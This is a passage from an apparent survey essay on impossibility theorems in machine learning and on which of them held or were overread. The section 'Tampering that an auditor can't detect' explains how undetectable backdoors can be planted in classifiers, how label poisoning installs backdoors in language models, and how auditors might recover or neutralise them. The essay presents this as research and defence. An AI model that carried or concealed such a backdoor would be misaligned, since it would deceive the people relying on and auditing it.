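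In another study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some saw attributions from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, others saw different kinds of explanation, and the rest saw only the model's predictions. None of the explanations helped people who had not been warned about spurious signals. Among those who had been warned, there was evidence that only a method that tests concepts chosen by the user helped, and only when the signals were visible.

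The theorem covers spurious features, but it does not explain all of these results, because only one of the four attribution methods tested, Integrated Gradients, is complete, and the others failed too. A simpler explanation fits most of the results: an attribution divides up the output for a single image, so it cannot highlight a tag that the image doesn't have. To separate the two causes, researchers could show people images that have the tag without warning them about it. If people still missed it, the choice of images could not be the reason.

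*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges the negative finding. It proposes a different measure for the same situation and argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown spurious correlations.

### Methods that disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who explained models as part of their work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a rejected loan for which two methods disagreed about whether a past bankruptcy counted for or against the denial. The researchers also tested six methods on four datasets and found that such disagreements are common. When they showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists, in 86 percent of the responses the participant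 either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or admitted to not knowing what to do.

Attribution methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. For model B, Integrated Gradients gives an attribution of 1 and the plain gradient is −3. Both are correct, because the output is 1 higher at the input than at the baseline, and at the input it falls by 3 per unit increase in the feature. The data scientists had trouble because they hadn't decided which of these they wanted to know, and Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy addresses the same problem.

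*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different attribution methods agree about them. This may help if it produces models with simpler behavior. For example, a straight line has the same average and local slope. But agreement alone is weak evidence that an explanation is right, since several methods can miss the same thing.

### Correlated features and retraining

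In a recent preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue for a different impossibility, that no ranking of features by importance can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear (strongly correlated). A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do. A stable ranking is the same for every model that training might produce. A complete ranking orders every pair of features without ties, which is unrelated to the other use of "complete" for attributions that add up to a total.

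The proof takes four lines. Suppose training can produce one model that relies more on income and another that relies more on the debt-to-income ratio. A complete ranking must put one of these features first, say income. A stable ranking must then put income first for both models, which is unfaithful to the second model.

This argument is valid, and the three researchers had a computer check it, but its conclusion depends on the premise that training produces models with opposite rankings. Caraker and colleagues use correlation only to argue that this premise holds, not in the proof itself, and they claim too much for it. They state one theorem for any data with correlated features, but its proof also requires the features to be interchangeable. Suppose feature X alone determines the outcome and feature Y is a noisy copy of X. With enough data, any reasonable training method will produce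 a model that relies more on X every time. Income and the debt-to-income ratio aren't interchangeable either, so the preprint may be wrong to describe their order as a coin flip.

Some of the preprint's other claims also need caution. For gradient boosting, which builds a model from a sequence of small decision trees, its formula predicts that when two features have a correlation of 0.9, the favored one will get 5.26 times the attribution of the other. In the preprint's own experiments, which counted how often the trees used each feature, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. The preprint also wrongly states that Bilodeau and colleagues proved completeness and linearity incompatible. SHAP has both properties.

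The practical warning may still be sound. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets, and recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties where the order is unclear. This advice suits a scientist who wants to know which features matter in general, but not an applicant whose application went through one particular model. That model may have relied on income even if another training run would have produced one that didn't.

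### Questions that attributions answer well

The best defense of SHAP is that it is a correct method for a different question. It takes the gap between one person's score and the average score and divides it among that person's features, using a fixed rule that treats every feature alike. If an applicant scored 30 points above average, attributing 17.5 points to income and 12.5 to debt is a reasonable explanation, and the theorem doesn't contradict it.

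Knowing that a model is simple can also make attributions informative about its behavior. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP attribution is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If income has a coefficient of 2 and the applicant earns 5 units less than average, the attribution is −10. Dividing by −5 recovers the coefficient, which is how much the model's output changes for each unit of added income. The sign alone can still mislead, because income's attribution is negative even though the applicant would benefit from earning more.

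Additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature, only partly avoid this problem. One attribution gives the height of a curve at one point, which isn't enough to determine the slope, as models A and B show. Attributions for many people trace out the whole curve.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general test of how much an explanation reveals. The test starts with all the functions that the model might be, given its prediction for one input, and keeps only those that would also get the same explanation. The explanation is uninformative if the remaining functions can fit random labels just as well as the starting set could. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative if we know only that the model is a decision tree, but informative if we also know that the tree is shallow.

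Plain gradients can also fail to describe a model, though the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't cover them. The function x + 0.001 × sin(10,000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its slope swings between −9 and 11, so the slope at one point tells you almost nothing about the function's overall trend. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but informative for functions whose slopes and curvature are small. This fits the observation that gradients of ordinary image classifiers usually look like noise, while those of classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes often make sense to people.

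They conclude that current explanations of single decisions are meaningless unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation also holds for similar inputs. This goes further than the proofs, because a trained network is not an arbitrary differentiable function, and training may favor functions for which gradients or SHAP values are informative. But no one can yet describe those functions precisely enough to tell when an attribution is informative.

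### Practice and regulation

Research practice has changed a little. *Prospector Heads* (2024) cites the theorem as a main motivation for its attribution method, which deliberately avoids both completeness and linearity. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the method, but this doesn't show that the method answers any particular question well. Methods with both properties still seem to be common, since in 2026 Caraker and colleagues described SHAP rankings as the most widely used way to explain predictions.

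Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, though lawyers still debate what it requires. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current methods for explaining single decisions would be appropriate under it. Article 13 requires developers to disclose known and foreseeable circumstances that may lead to certain risks, and Caraker and colleagues argue that unstable rankings are such a circumstance. These are researchers' opinions rather than legal rulings, and neither Article makes a theorem about attributions a legal test.

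A lender could instead give a rejected applicant a counterfactual explanation, which is a change that would have led to approval, such as earning $5,000 more. The lender can verify it by querying the model once. Günther and colleagues count such explanations as uninformative too, unless the model's output is known to change gradually, because one approved point reveals little about the rest of the function. The applicant may not care about the rest of the function, but that query doesn't guarantee approval if they go on to earn $6,000 more. The lender would have to query the model again to check.

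## Limits of information and limits of computation

If a lender's model has 60 features that can each go up or down, testing every combination at a billion per second would take 36 years. The answer exists, but finding it this way takes too long. An adviser couldn't work out from gym records whether Anna or Ben benefits from exercising, even with unlimited computing, because the records don't contain the answer.

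A failure caused by too little information can look the same as one caused by too little computation, but they need different remedies. In the parity problem, we can calculate both limits and see how far apart they are.

### Parity with hidden bits

Suppose each example is a string of n random bits, labeled by whether the number of ones among k of those bits is odd or even. The learner has to find out which k bits determine the label.

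With n = 100 and k = 10, there are about 17 trillion possible sets of bits. A wrong set predicts the right label half the time, so each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 54 examples, the chance that any wrong set still fits is below one in 1,000. In general, the number of examples needed grows only as k log n.

Finding the set takes far more work. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, explain that methods based on statistical queries need on the order of n^k queries. A statistical query returns the average of some quantity over the data, with a small error. Here n^k is 10^20, but this estimate ignores constant factors, which matter at this size. A computer that tried all 17 trillion sets at a billion per second would finish in about five hours. With k = 20, it would need 17,000 years, although 79 examples would still determine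 the answer.

Averages help so little because a nearly correct guess predicts the labels no better than a completely wrong one. Suppose a guess includes nine of the ten correct bits and one wrong bit. Its prediction differs from the label whenever the wrong bit differs from the missing one, which happens half the time. The learner therefore can't find the bits one by one.

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, also relies on averages, because at each step it calculates how the average loss would change with each parameter. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, cite a bound on how much this gradient depends on which bits count. The gradient typically varies between sets of bits by at most F/√N, where N is the number of possible sets and F measures how strongly the network's output responds to its parameters.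 With 17 trillion sets, that is F divided by about four million. An average over n random examples fluctuates by roughly F/√n, so detecting this difference would take trillions of examples.

Kim and Suzuki prove that, when k grows in proportion to n, gradient methods trained only on final answers can't do noticeably better than guessing within a limited number of steps. They assume that each gradient contains a small, possibly worst-case error and that the method never compares one example with another.

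A method that compares examples can do much better. Each example gives an equation about which bits count, and a little over 100 examples are enough to solve for all 100 unknowns. Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations, does this in about a million operations. So the limit applies only to methods that don't compare examples. But if even a small share of the labels are wrong, the equations contradict each other and elimination fails. Researchers believe every method then needs a number of steps that grows as n to a power proportional to k.

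Real networks behave much as the theory predicts. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on strings of n bits, of which only k affected the answer, with n up to 30 and k up to four. Every kind solved the task within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of runs, for at least one of the learning rates tried. The number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k, and faster still on longer strings. Accuracy stayed near chance for most of the training, then rose suddenly. The networks were not searching at random, because some runs would then have succeeded early by luck, and none did.

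### Showing the intermediate steps

Someone who already knows which bits count can make parity easy to learn by including the intermediate steps in the training data. With ten such bits, the data can give the parity of two bits at a time and then combine those results, reaching the answer in nine steps. At each step, the learner only has to find which two earlier values were combined, out of about 5,000 pairs. Over all nine steps, it has about 48,000 possibilities to consider instead of 17 trillion.

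Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that a simple recurrent network can learn parity in polynomial time from data that include intermediate steps, so the work grows only as a fixed power of n. They extended the result to every function computable in polynomial time, provided the training data contain enough intermediate steps. Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single update. The transformer needs somewhat more than n² examples, and during training each step must start from the correct earlier steps instead of the model's own.

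Kim and Suzuki also tested this on 100,000 strings of 64 bits each, where 32 of the bits determined the answer. A model trained only on final answers learned nothing and gave almost the same output for every string. A model that received the correct earlier steps solved the task. A model that had to build on its own steps during training accumulated errors and failed, unless it also checked those steps for consistency.

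Similar training helps with more useful tasks. Wies and colleagues cite a study in which a language model added eight-digit numbers correctly about 35 percent of the time without intermediate calculations and more than 99 percent of the time with them. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a better learning bound with intermediate steps for the parity of all the bits. The transformers that Altabaa and colleagues tested failed to learn this task. According to *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026), training in stages can also overcome the barrier.

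The final answers to 54 examples already determine the ten bits, so the intermediate steps add no information. They put the same information in a form that gradient descent can use. But someone has to supply the steps, and nobody can write out the correct ones in advance for a problem that hasn't been solved.

### Training a three-node network

In the late 1980s, researchers were training neural networks with a new but slow algorithm and wondered whether a fast one existed. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest studied a network with two hidden nodes and one output node. Each node adds up its weighted inputs and outputs "yes" if the total passes a threshold. They asked whether any choice of weights and thresholds makes the network fit every example in a given training set.

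A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. It is NP-complete if a computer can also quickly translate every other problem in NP into it. A fast method that solved every instance of one NP-complete problem would therefore provide a fast method for every problem in NP, including many that people have tried to solve efficiently for decades. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

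Blum and Rivest's proof translates set splitting, a known NP-complete problem, into network training. In set splitting, we are given items and groups of those items, and must divide the items into two camps so that no group lies entirely in one camp. Each item becomes a training example with a single 1 in that item's position and the label "no". Each group becomes an example with a 1 for every member and the label "yes". An example with only zeros is also labeled "yes".

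Suppose the output node answers yes only when both hidden nodes do. Then at least one hidden node must reject each item, and we can divide the items by which node rejects them. If one node rejected every member of a group, each member's weight would be negative enough by itself to push the total below the threshold. The group's own example adds these weights together, so the node would reject that example too, contradicting its "yes" label. Weights that fit the data therefore give a valid split. The proof also shows that a valid split gives weights that fit the data, and it uses six extra examples to rule out other ways for the output node to combine the hidden nodes' answers.

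People later trained networks with billions of parameters, which doesn't contradict the theorem. The theorem concerns the worst training sets, such as those that encode a difficult splitting problem, and ordinary data, such as photographs of birds, isn't chosen to do that. The theorem also requires a perfect fit, but accepting an approximate fit doesn't by itself remove the difficulty. Blum and Rivest cite an earlier proof by Judd that, for some irregular networks, fitting just two-thirds of the examples is also NP-complete. Approximation also can't be the main reason for the later success, because large image classifiers often fit nearly all of their training data.

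The fixed, small network probably matters more. Blum and Rivest show this with a version whose output node answers yes when exactly one hidden node does. Training this version is also NP-complete, but a single node can fit the same examples if it also receives the product of every pair of inputs. This works because the answer depends on whether two weighted sums have opposite signs, and so on the sign of their product, which is a weighted sum of the inputs and their pairwise products. With 100 original inputs, the node receives 5,050 in total, and a standard method finds its weights in polynomial time. Blum and Rivest also point out that a different network or encoding might make a hard training problem easy.

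Assuming that instances are typical doesn't always make a hard problem easy. A verifier for neural networks has to find an input that breaks a given rule or prove that there is none. A little random noise can make a problem easy when its hard cases depend on finely tuned parameters, as they do for the simplex method. But *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) proves, under a standard assumption, that no exact verifier is fast on all networks even after such noise is added. Verifiers can still be fast on many of the networks that people build, and according to the paper, they keep improving.

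### Learning tasks as hard as breaking a code

Blum and Rivest's theorem fixes the form of the learner's answer, so a larger network can get around it. Kearns and Valiant removed that restriction in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, proving that certain tasks are hard whatever form the answer takes, as long as a computer can evaluate it efficiently.

Their argument treats an eavesdropper as a learner. In public-key cryptography, Alice publishes a program that anyone can use to encrypt messages to her, but only she has the key to decrypt them. Eve can encrypt as many messages as she likes, and each gives her a labeled example, with the encrypted message as the input and the original as the label. If she could learn the decryption rule from these examples, she could read everyone's messages to Alice. A small circuit containing Alice's key computes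 this rule, so the learning problem has a small solution.

Kearns and Valiant applied this to Boolean formulas, finite automata (simple machines with limited memory) and threshold circuits, which resemble simple neural networks. An efficient method for learning any of these from examples drawn from an arbitrary distribution would break RSA, a widely used encryption method, even if its predictions were only slightly better than guessing. *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* showed, under similar assumptions, that letting the learner choose its own inputs doesn't generally help with formulas or threshold circuits.

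Kearns and Valiant contrast public-key codes with the one-time pad, where the limit is information. Alice and Bob meet beforehand and write down a long list of random bits. To send a bit, Bob flips it if the next bit on the list is 1 and leaves it alone if it is 0. Eve sees a 0 or a 1 with equal probability whichever bit he meant, so she learns nothing about it, even with unlimited computing power. With a public-key code, the coded message and the published program together determine the original, so only the time needed to work it out protects Bob.

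These theorems imply little about ordinary data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the hard examples in such proofs come from encrypted random messages, so the proofs don't show that practical networks are unlearnable. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) notes that a model's reasoning steps can reveal enough to make a cryptographically hard task easy, but finds the question more delicate when the steps come from several reasoners who work differently.

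### Robust classifiers that exist but can't be found

Limits on computation might also explain why image classifiers are so easy to mislead. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

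They use the same kind of counting as in the parity problem to argue that a shortage of data is not the obstacle to robustness. If one of N candidate classifiers is robust, a learner can test them all on the same examples and discard those that fail. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of N, although the testing may take exponentially long. For the two clouds of points that Schmidt and colleagues studied, robustness needs at most about d examples in d dimensions, while ordinary accuracy needs only one.

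Bubeck and colleagues then construct a task where computation is the obstacle. In most directions, the data look like random noise. The two classes are well separated only within a small set of randomly chosen directions, and even there the data resemble noise so closely that averages barely show the difference. A simple linear classifier does well on unaltered inputs, and a moderate number of examples contains enough information to find a classifier that also resists large changes. But any method based on statistical queries needs exponentially many queries to find a classifier that resists even small changes.

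The limit applies only to methods that use statistical queries, and other methods can sometimes avoid such limits, as Gaussian elimination does for the parity problem. Bubeck and colleagues argue that the known exceptions all involve equations like those in the parity problem, while their task uses real numbers. They believe the task is hard for every method but can't prove it. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) describes tasks where a robust classifier exists but even running one takes too long.

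Nobody has shown that photographs have this structure. People recognize altered photographs quickly, which suggests that running a robust classifier doesn't take too much computation, but training one still might. The progress made with synthetic images on CIFAR-10 is consistent with a computational limit, but also with earlier researchers not having found the right algorithm.

An attacker's computing power is limited too. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) examines whether one could protect a classifier by making harmful changes too hard to find, even though they exist.

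### Tampering that an auditor can't detect

A bank that buys a loan model from another company may want to know whether the company has built in a backdoor, a hidden way to control the model's output. For example, a dishonest supplier could charge applicants to learn which small change to their details would guarantee approval.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a supplier can add a backdoor to any classifier so that an auditor who can only run the classifier will not find any input where it differs from the original. This assumes that the auditor has realistic computing power and that digital signatures are secure. For two kinds of model, they proved that even an auditor with the full model and its training data can't tell whether it has a backdoor. That result assumes that certain other problems are as hard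 as cryptographers believe.

Good test results therefore don't show that a model is free of tampering. It is just as hard to certify robustness by inspecting a finished model. If a supplier could plant an undetectable backdoor in a perfectly robust classifier, no efficient auditor could tell the tampered model from the original, yet a small change to any input could mislead it. The bank would have to trust the supplier or check how it trained the model, including the random choices it made. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that such checks are expensive, and they are harder when the bank is paying for the supplier's expertise. Further training by the bank may not remove the backdoor.

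The record of deployed systems can't show how often this happens, because a successful case would pass every inspection. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who influence a model only through the labels of its training examples, a case Kaneko (2026) considers in the preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. There, the training process has learned the secret rule from labeled examples, so a defender with as many such examples as the attacker used can run the same process and recover the rule. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

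Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret rule was easy, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. The result concerns recovering the rule, not noticing that a model has one. The defender also needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which may be hard to get.

Sometimes a user can remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, illustrate this with a program for addition that gives wrong answers on 15 percent of inputs. Instead of asking for 20 + 30, we can pick a random number such as 7, ask for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, and then ask for the sum of the two results. All three answers are correct about 61 percent of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes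 an error very unlikely, even if someone has deliberately corrupted the answer to 20 + 30.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar guarantees for machine learning models, in results they call preliminary. They assume nothing about the model that can't be checked, but they do need an assumption about the task, for example that the true answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial. Addition has a known structure that lets us compute the same answer in other ways, but nobody has shown that loan decisions or photographs have such a structure.

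### Which limits give way

When a learning method fails, one useful check is to keep the data fixed and change everything else. If a larger network, a longer search or a different algorithm then succeeds, the data contained the answer and the limit was computational. Repeated failure is harder to interpret, because an untried algorithm might still succeed. Someone who has tried only gradient descent on fifty-four examples of the parity problem could wrongly conclude that the examples don't contain the answer.

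Overcoming an information limit requires a further assumption or new evidence, such as whether Anna or Ben would buy the useless membership card. Computing power helps only after that. But a team with a deadline also can't use an answer that takes 17,000 years to compute, so it may need new data for either kind of limit.

A computational limit leaves more options than an information limit. A larger network avoided the limit that Blum and Rivest proved, and training data with intermediate steps avoided the limit for parity. In other cases, typical instances are easy or an approximate answer is good enough. These approaches may not always work, though. Cryptography depends on computational limits, which many people have strong reasons to overcome. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), neural networks have not broken any standardized cryptographic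 method, and nobody expects them to. Weak training alone can't explain this, because codebreakers have also tried many other algorithms.

Cryptographers design codes to rule out the workarounds available for other hard problems. They choose keys at random from a range where almost every key is hard to find, so typical cases are hard too. They also make a nearly correct key useless, which rules out approximation. Kearns and Valiant's theorem applies to any form of answer, so using a larger network doesn't get around it. Eve can produce unlimited examples, but the intermediate steps of decryption stay inside Alice's computer. Codes do fail when those steps leak. Attackers have recovered keys by measuring how long a device takes to decrypt messages or how much power it uses.

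Computational limits are therefore most likely to last when someone has designed the problem to be hard. This is true of a backdoor, where the supplier chooses what the auditor has to find, but not of most photographs or sentences. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, however, argues that a random linear map, a common building block of networks, is cryptographically hard in itself, even though no one intended it to be.

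Even well-designed codes rest on assumptions that nobody has proved. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA by factoring large numbers quickly, but it would not help Eve read a message protected by a one-time pad. She could read that message only if she had a copy of the list of random bits, or if Alice and Bob used the same bits twice.

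## What separates the theorems that held from those that were overread

Blum and Rivest's theorem concerned one small network, and larger networks got around it. But whether a limit lasts doesn't depend only on whether it applies to a particular design or to every learner. Of three famous theorems that people overread, two apply to every learner, however much computing power it has.

### Perceptrons, grammars and free lunches

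Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) studied machines made of many detectors, each of which looks at some of the pixels in a black and white image. The machine adds up the detectors' weighted votes and answers yes if the total passes a threshold. Minsky and Papert proved that such a machine can tell whether the number of black pixels is odd only if at least one single detector looks at all the pixels. The correct answer depends only on the number of black pixels, m, so we can average the votes over every rearrangement of the pixels and keep the answers correct. If no detector looks at more than k pixels, the averaged total is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. As m rises from 0 to n, the number of pixels in the image, this total has to cross the threshold at each of the n steps. A polynomial of degree k can cross a fixed level at most k times, so k must be at least n.

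The proof does not cover networks whose hidden neurons receive input from the whole image. Minsky and Papert guessed that further layers would add little, but they did not prove it. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s, by which time researchers could train networks with several layers. According to the official history, Minsky and Papert's book had shown that researchers should abandon neural networks. Olazaran later attributed this interpretation to the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach based on explicit rules. Papert (1988) complained that the standard history had given him a role in something like a fairy tale.

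In 1967 Mark Gold asked whether a learner could identify a language from correct sentences alone. The learner hears one sentence at a time, guesses a language after each, and succeeds if it eventually settles on the right one. Gold proved that no learner can do this for every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. Suppose the infinite language consists of "a", "aa", "aaa" and so on. A teacher repeats "a" until the learner guesses that the language contains only "a", which must happen eventually because the learner has to be able to learn that finite language too. The teacher then adds "aa" and repeats both until the learner guesses that the language contains only those two, and continues in the same way with each longer sentence. The learner eventually hears every sentence of the infinite language but never settles on a guess.

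*One Model for the Learning of Language* (2017) reports that linguists and cognitive scientists took Gold's theorem to mean that learners must have innate constraints. *The Complexity of Learning Principles and Parameters Grammars* (2012) notes that people often cite the theorem as proof that part of syntax is innate. But the proof needs a teacher who can choose sentences to mislead the learner. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* attributes the negative result to the requirement that the learner succeed on every possible sequence of sentences. Such a teacher could repeat the sentence "a" 50 times, but if "a" makes up half of what speakers of the infinite language say, the probability of a learner hearing only "a" 50 times in a row from them is about one in 10^15.

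Language models have since learned to write grammatical sentences from ordinary text. *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?* (2024) explains that they learn by predicting the next word, so the text itself supplies the correct answers. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) argues that the models needed far more text than any child hears, and that narrowing down the possible languages in advance is itself a kind of innate constraint. Both points are fair, and the models don't show how children learn. But the nativist argument, as *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) sets it out, concludes that learners need biases specific to language. Gold's theorem shows only that something has to be restricted, which could be the set of languages, the order of the sentences or the definition of success.

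The no-free-lunch theorems compare algorithms across all possible problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with someone who predicts each morning whether breakfast will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories. Any rule for predicting from past breakfasts gets all three days right in one history, two days right in three histories, one day right in three histories, and no days right in one history. Every rule is therefore right half the time on average across the eight histories, whether it predicts that breakfast will stay the same or change.

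David Wolpert proved no-free-lunch theorems for learning in the 1990s, and he and Macready proved similar ones for search in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). Averaged over all possible functions, an algorithm that climbs toward higher values finds the maximum no faster than one that descends.

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) reports that people often use the no free lunch theorems to argue that no general-purpose algorithm exists and that researchers should concentrate on specific domains. Yet one type of network, the transformer, now works well on text, images and computer code. The theorems average over all possible problems, giving each equal weight. Under that assumption the past is no guide to the future, so even after a thousand years of blue skies, tomorrow's sky would be as likely to be green as blue.

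*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks suit this structure well. Programs shorter than 900 bits can produce fewer than one in 10^30 of the possible ways to label 1,000 items yes or no. But the labels people want to predict usually have much simpler explanations than a random list.

### Which differences sort the cases?

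The range of methods a theorem covers does not determine whether it was overread. Minsky and Papert's theorem, which covers one design, and Gold's, which covers every learner, were both overread. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues held, although it covers only attribution methods that are complete and linear, which include the most popular ones.

Checking the premises against real data works much better. Anyone with ProPublica's table can see that the base rates differ and that COMPAS makes mistakes. Training a classifier that gets 990 out of 1,000 new images right refutes the premise of the no-free-lunch theorems, because that accuracy would be practically impossible if past examples carried no information about new ones.

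People could have made these checks at the time, since in each case someone identified the weak premise long before anyone built a system that succeeded. The reviewer H. D. Block objected in 1970 that Minsky and Papert had studied a severely limited class of machines. *Throwing fuel on the embers* (2016) points out that Gold himself noted that his proof fails if the sentences come in a helpful order. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, the first responses to Wolpert's theorems focused on the equal weighting of problems.

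The theorems that held also forbid exactly what people wanted. Defendants wanted equal error rates and Northpointe wanted predictive parity. Hospitals want accurate models that don't store patients' details. But hardly anyone wanted to count black pixels with small detectors, identify a language from a malicious teacher, or have an algorithm that beats others on random noise. People wanted machines that see, learn to speak and work on many practical problems, and they thought a proof about a stricter goal ruled these out too.

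Whether a theorem still applies when approximate success is enough is an imperfect guide to whether it held or was overread. Approximation helps with Gold's theorem, because a learner only needs to be probably right about ordinary speech. But Minsky and Papert's machines can do little better than chance at telling whether the number of black pixels is odd when the detectors are small and the image is large. The no-free-lunch theorems also rule out approximate success when all problems have equal weight. Approximation partly eases the fairness conflict, since COMPAS could come within five points of equality on three measures by moving the disparity to a fourth.

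The remaining candidate, how a theorem's limit can be overcome, doesn't fully separate the two groups. More layers and a way to train them solved the problem in *Perceptrons*, whereas no network can decide which fairness criterion matters most. This suggests that a theorem lasts when overcoming its limit takes a value judgement or information from outside the data. But two of the overread results also take outside information to overcome. Getting around Gold's theorem takes an assumption about how people choose their sentences, and getting around the no-free-lunch theorems takes one about which patterns are likely. Ordinary data collection can also weaken one of the theorems that held, because more examples of each rare kind reduce the need to memorize.

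Whether ordinary use would expose a wrong assumption may matter more. A model with wrong assumptions about language predicts the next word badly, and its developers notice. But if a waiter wrongly assumes that customers order what they like, every later order will still fit that assumption. This explains why a theorem about language became harmless in practice while a similar theorem about values did not. It does not explain every case, because a lender can discover a misleading attribution by running the model again.

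The table compares the theorems on these points. The limit on fairness counts as informational because only better information about people would help. The limit in *Perceptrons* counts as computational because the image contains all the information needed for the answer, though this limit concerns the machine's design rather than its speed.

| Theorem | Methods covered | Do the premises hold in practice? | Did people want the forbidden goal? | Does it survive approximation? | Way out | Kind of limit |
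|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness criteria | All | Yes, by counting | Yes, though some dispute that they should | Partly | Choose a criterion, or predict almost perfectly | Informational |
| Values from behaviour | All | Yes, if behaviour is the only evidence | Yes | Yes | Assume something about mistakes, or use other evidence | Informational |
| Feature attribution | Complete and linear ones | Yes | Yes | Yes | Query the model directly | Informational for someone who sees only the attributions |
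| Memorization | All | Partly, judging by the removal of images | Yes | Yes, at a measurable cost | Collect more rare examples, or accept lower accuracy | Informational |
| Robustness | All, in most of the theorems | Unknown for photographs | Yes | Yes, if the premises hold | Perhaps more data, computing power and better training | Either |
| Perceptrons | One design | Not for later networks | No | Yes | More layers and a way to train them | Computational |
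| Gold | All | Not for ordinary speech | No | No | Assume something about how people choose sentences | Informational |
| No free lunch | All | No | No | Yes | Assume that some patterns are likelier than others | Informational |

The kind of limit doesn't separate the theorems that held from those that were overread either, since two of the three overread ones concern the information a learner receives rather than its computing power. More computing power would not have helped a learner with Gold's teacher, but a different teacher could.

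### Robustness and the danger of hindsight

Leaving robustness aside, two columns separate the four theorems that held from the three that were overread: whether the premises hold and whether people wanted the forbidden goal. This split is unsurprising, because meeting the premises and wanting the goal are part of what it means for a theorem to constrain a real system. The columns describe what to check, but they don't independently explain why some theorems last.

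With so few cases, a column could also fit by luck. A yes-or-no column filled in by coin toss has a 1 in 64 chance of separating these seven theorems perfectly, whether "yes" marks the ones that held or the ones that were overread. With six such columns, the chance that at least one does so is about 9 percent. The real columns aren't random, but anyone who chooses them already knows which theorems held and could favor columns that fit.

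The results on robustness don't fit either group. They resemble the theorems that held in that people want robust classifiers and real ones fail in roughly the predicted way. But nobody knows whether the premises hold for photographs, and better training, larger networks and more images have already made classifiers much more robust. In those respects, the results resemble the ones in *Perceptrons*.

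If someone eventually builds an image classifier that is both robust and fully accurate, textbooks will probably list these theorems among the overread ones. If progress stops well short of that, the theorems may come to look like correct predictions, even though poor training methods could have caused the same result. We can't predict which will happen from the columns, because the entry in the most important one is "unknown".

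Memorization is also a mixed case. Feldman's theorem fits the experiments on image classifiers but explains little of the text that researchers extract from language models. A theorem can explain a failure in one kind of system but very little of a similar failure in another.

### Applying the differences to disentangled representations

A fairer test is to apply the differences to a theorem that wasn't used to choose them. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) studied methods that try to discover the separate factors behind a set of images, such as an object's size, color and position. In a disentangled representation, changing one factor changes only one of the numbers that describe the image. In the unsupervised version, the learner is given only the images, not the factors.

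The theorem shows that this is impossible in general. Suppose two factors, a and b, produce the images, and both follow independent normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now define

c = (a + b)/√2 and d = (a − b)/√2.

The factors c and d are also independent and have the same distributions as a and b. We can recover a and b from them, so a process that starts from c and d can produce exactly the same images. A representation that separates a from b mixes c with d, and vice versa. We can't tell from the images which pair is the real one. Locatello and colleagues prove that infinitely many such alternatives exist for any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density, not just normally distributed ones.

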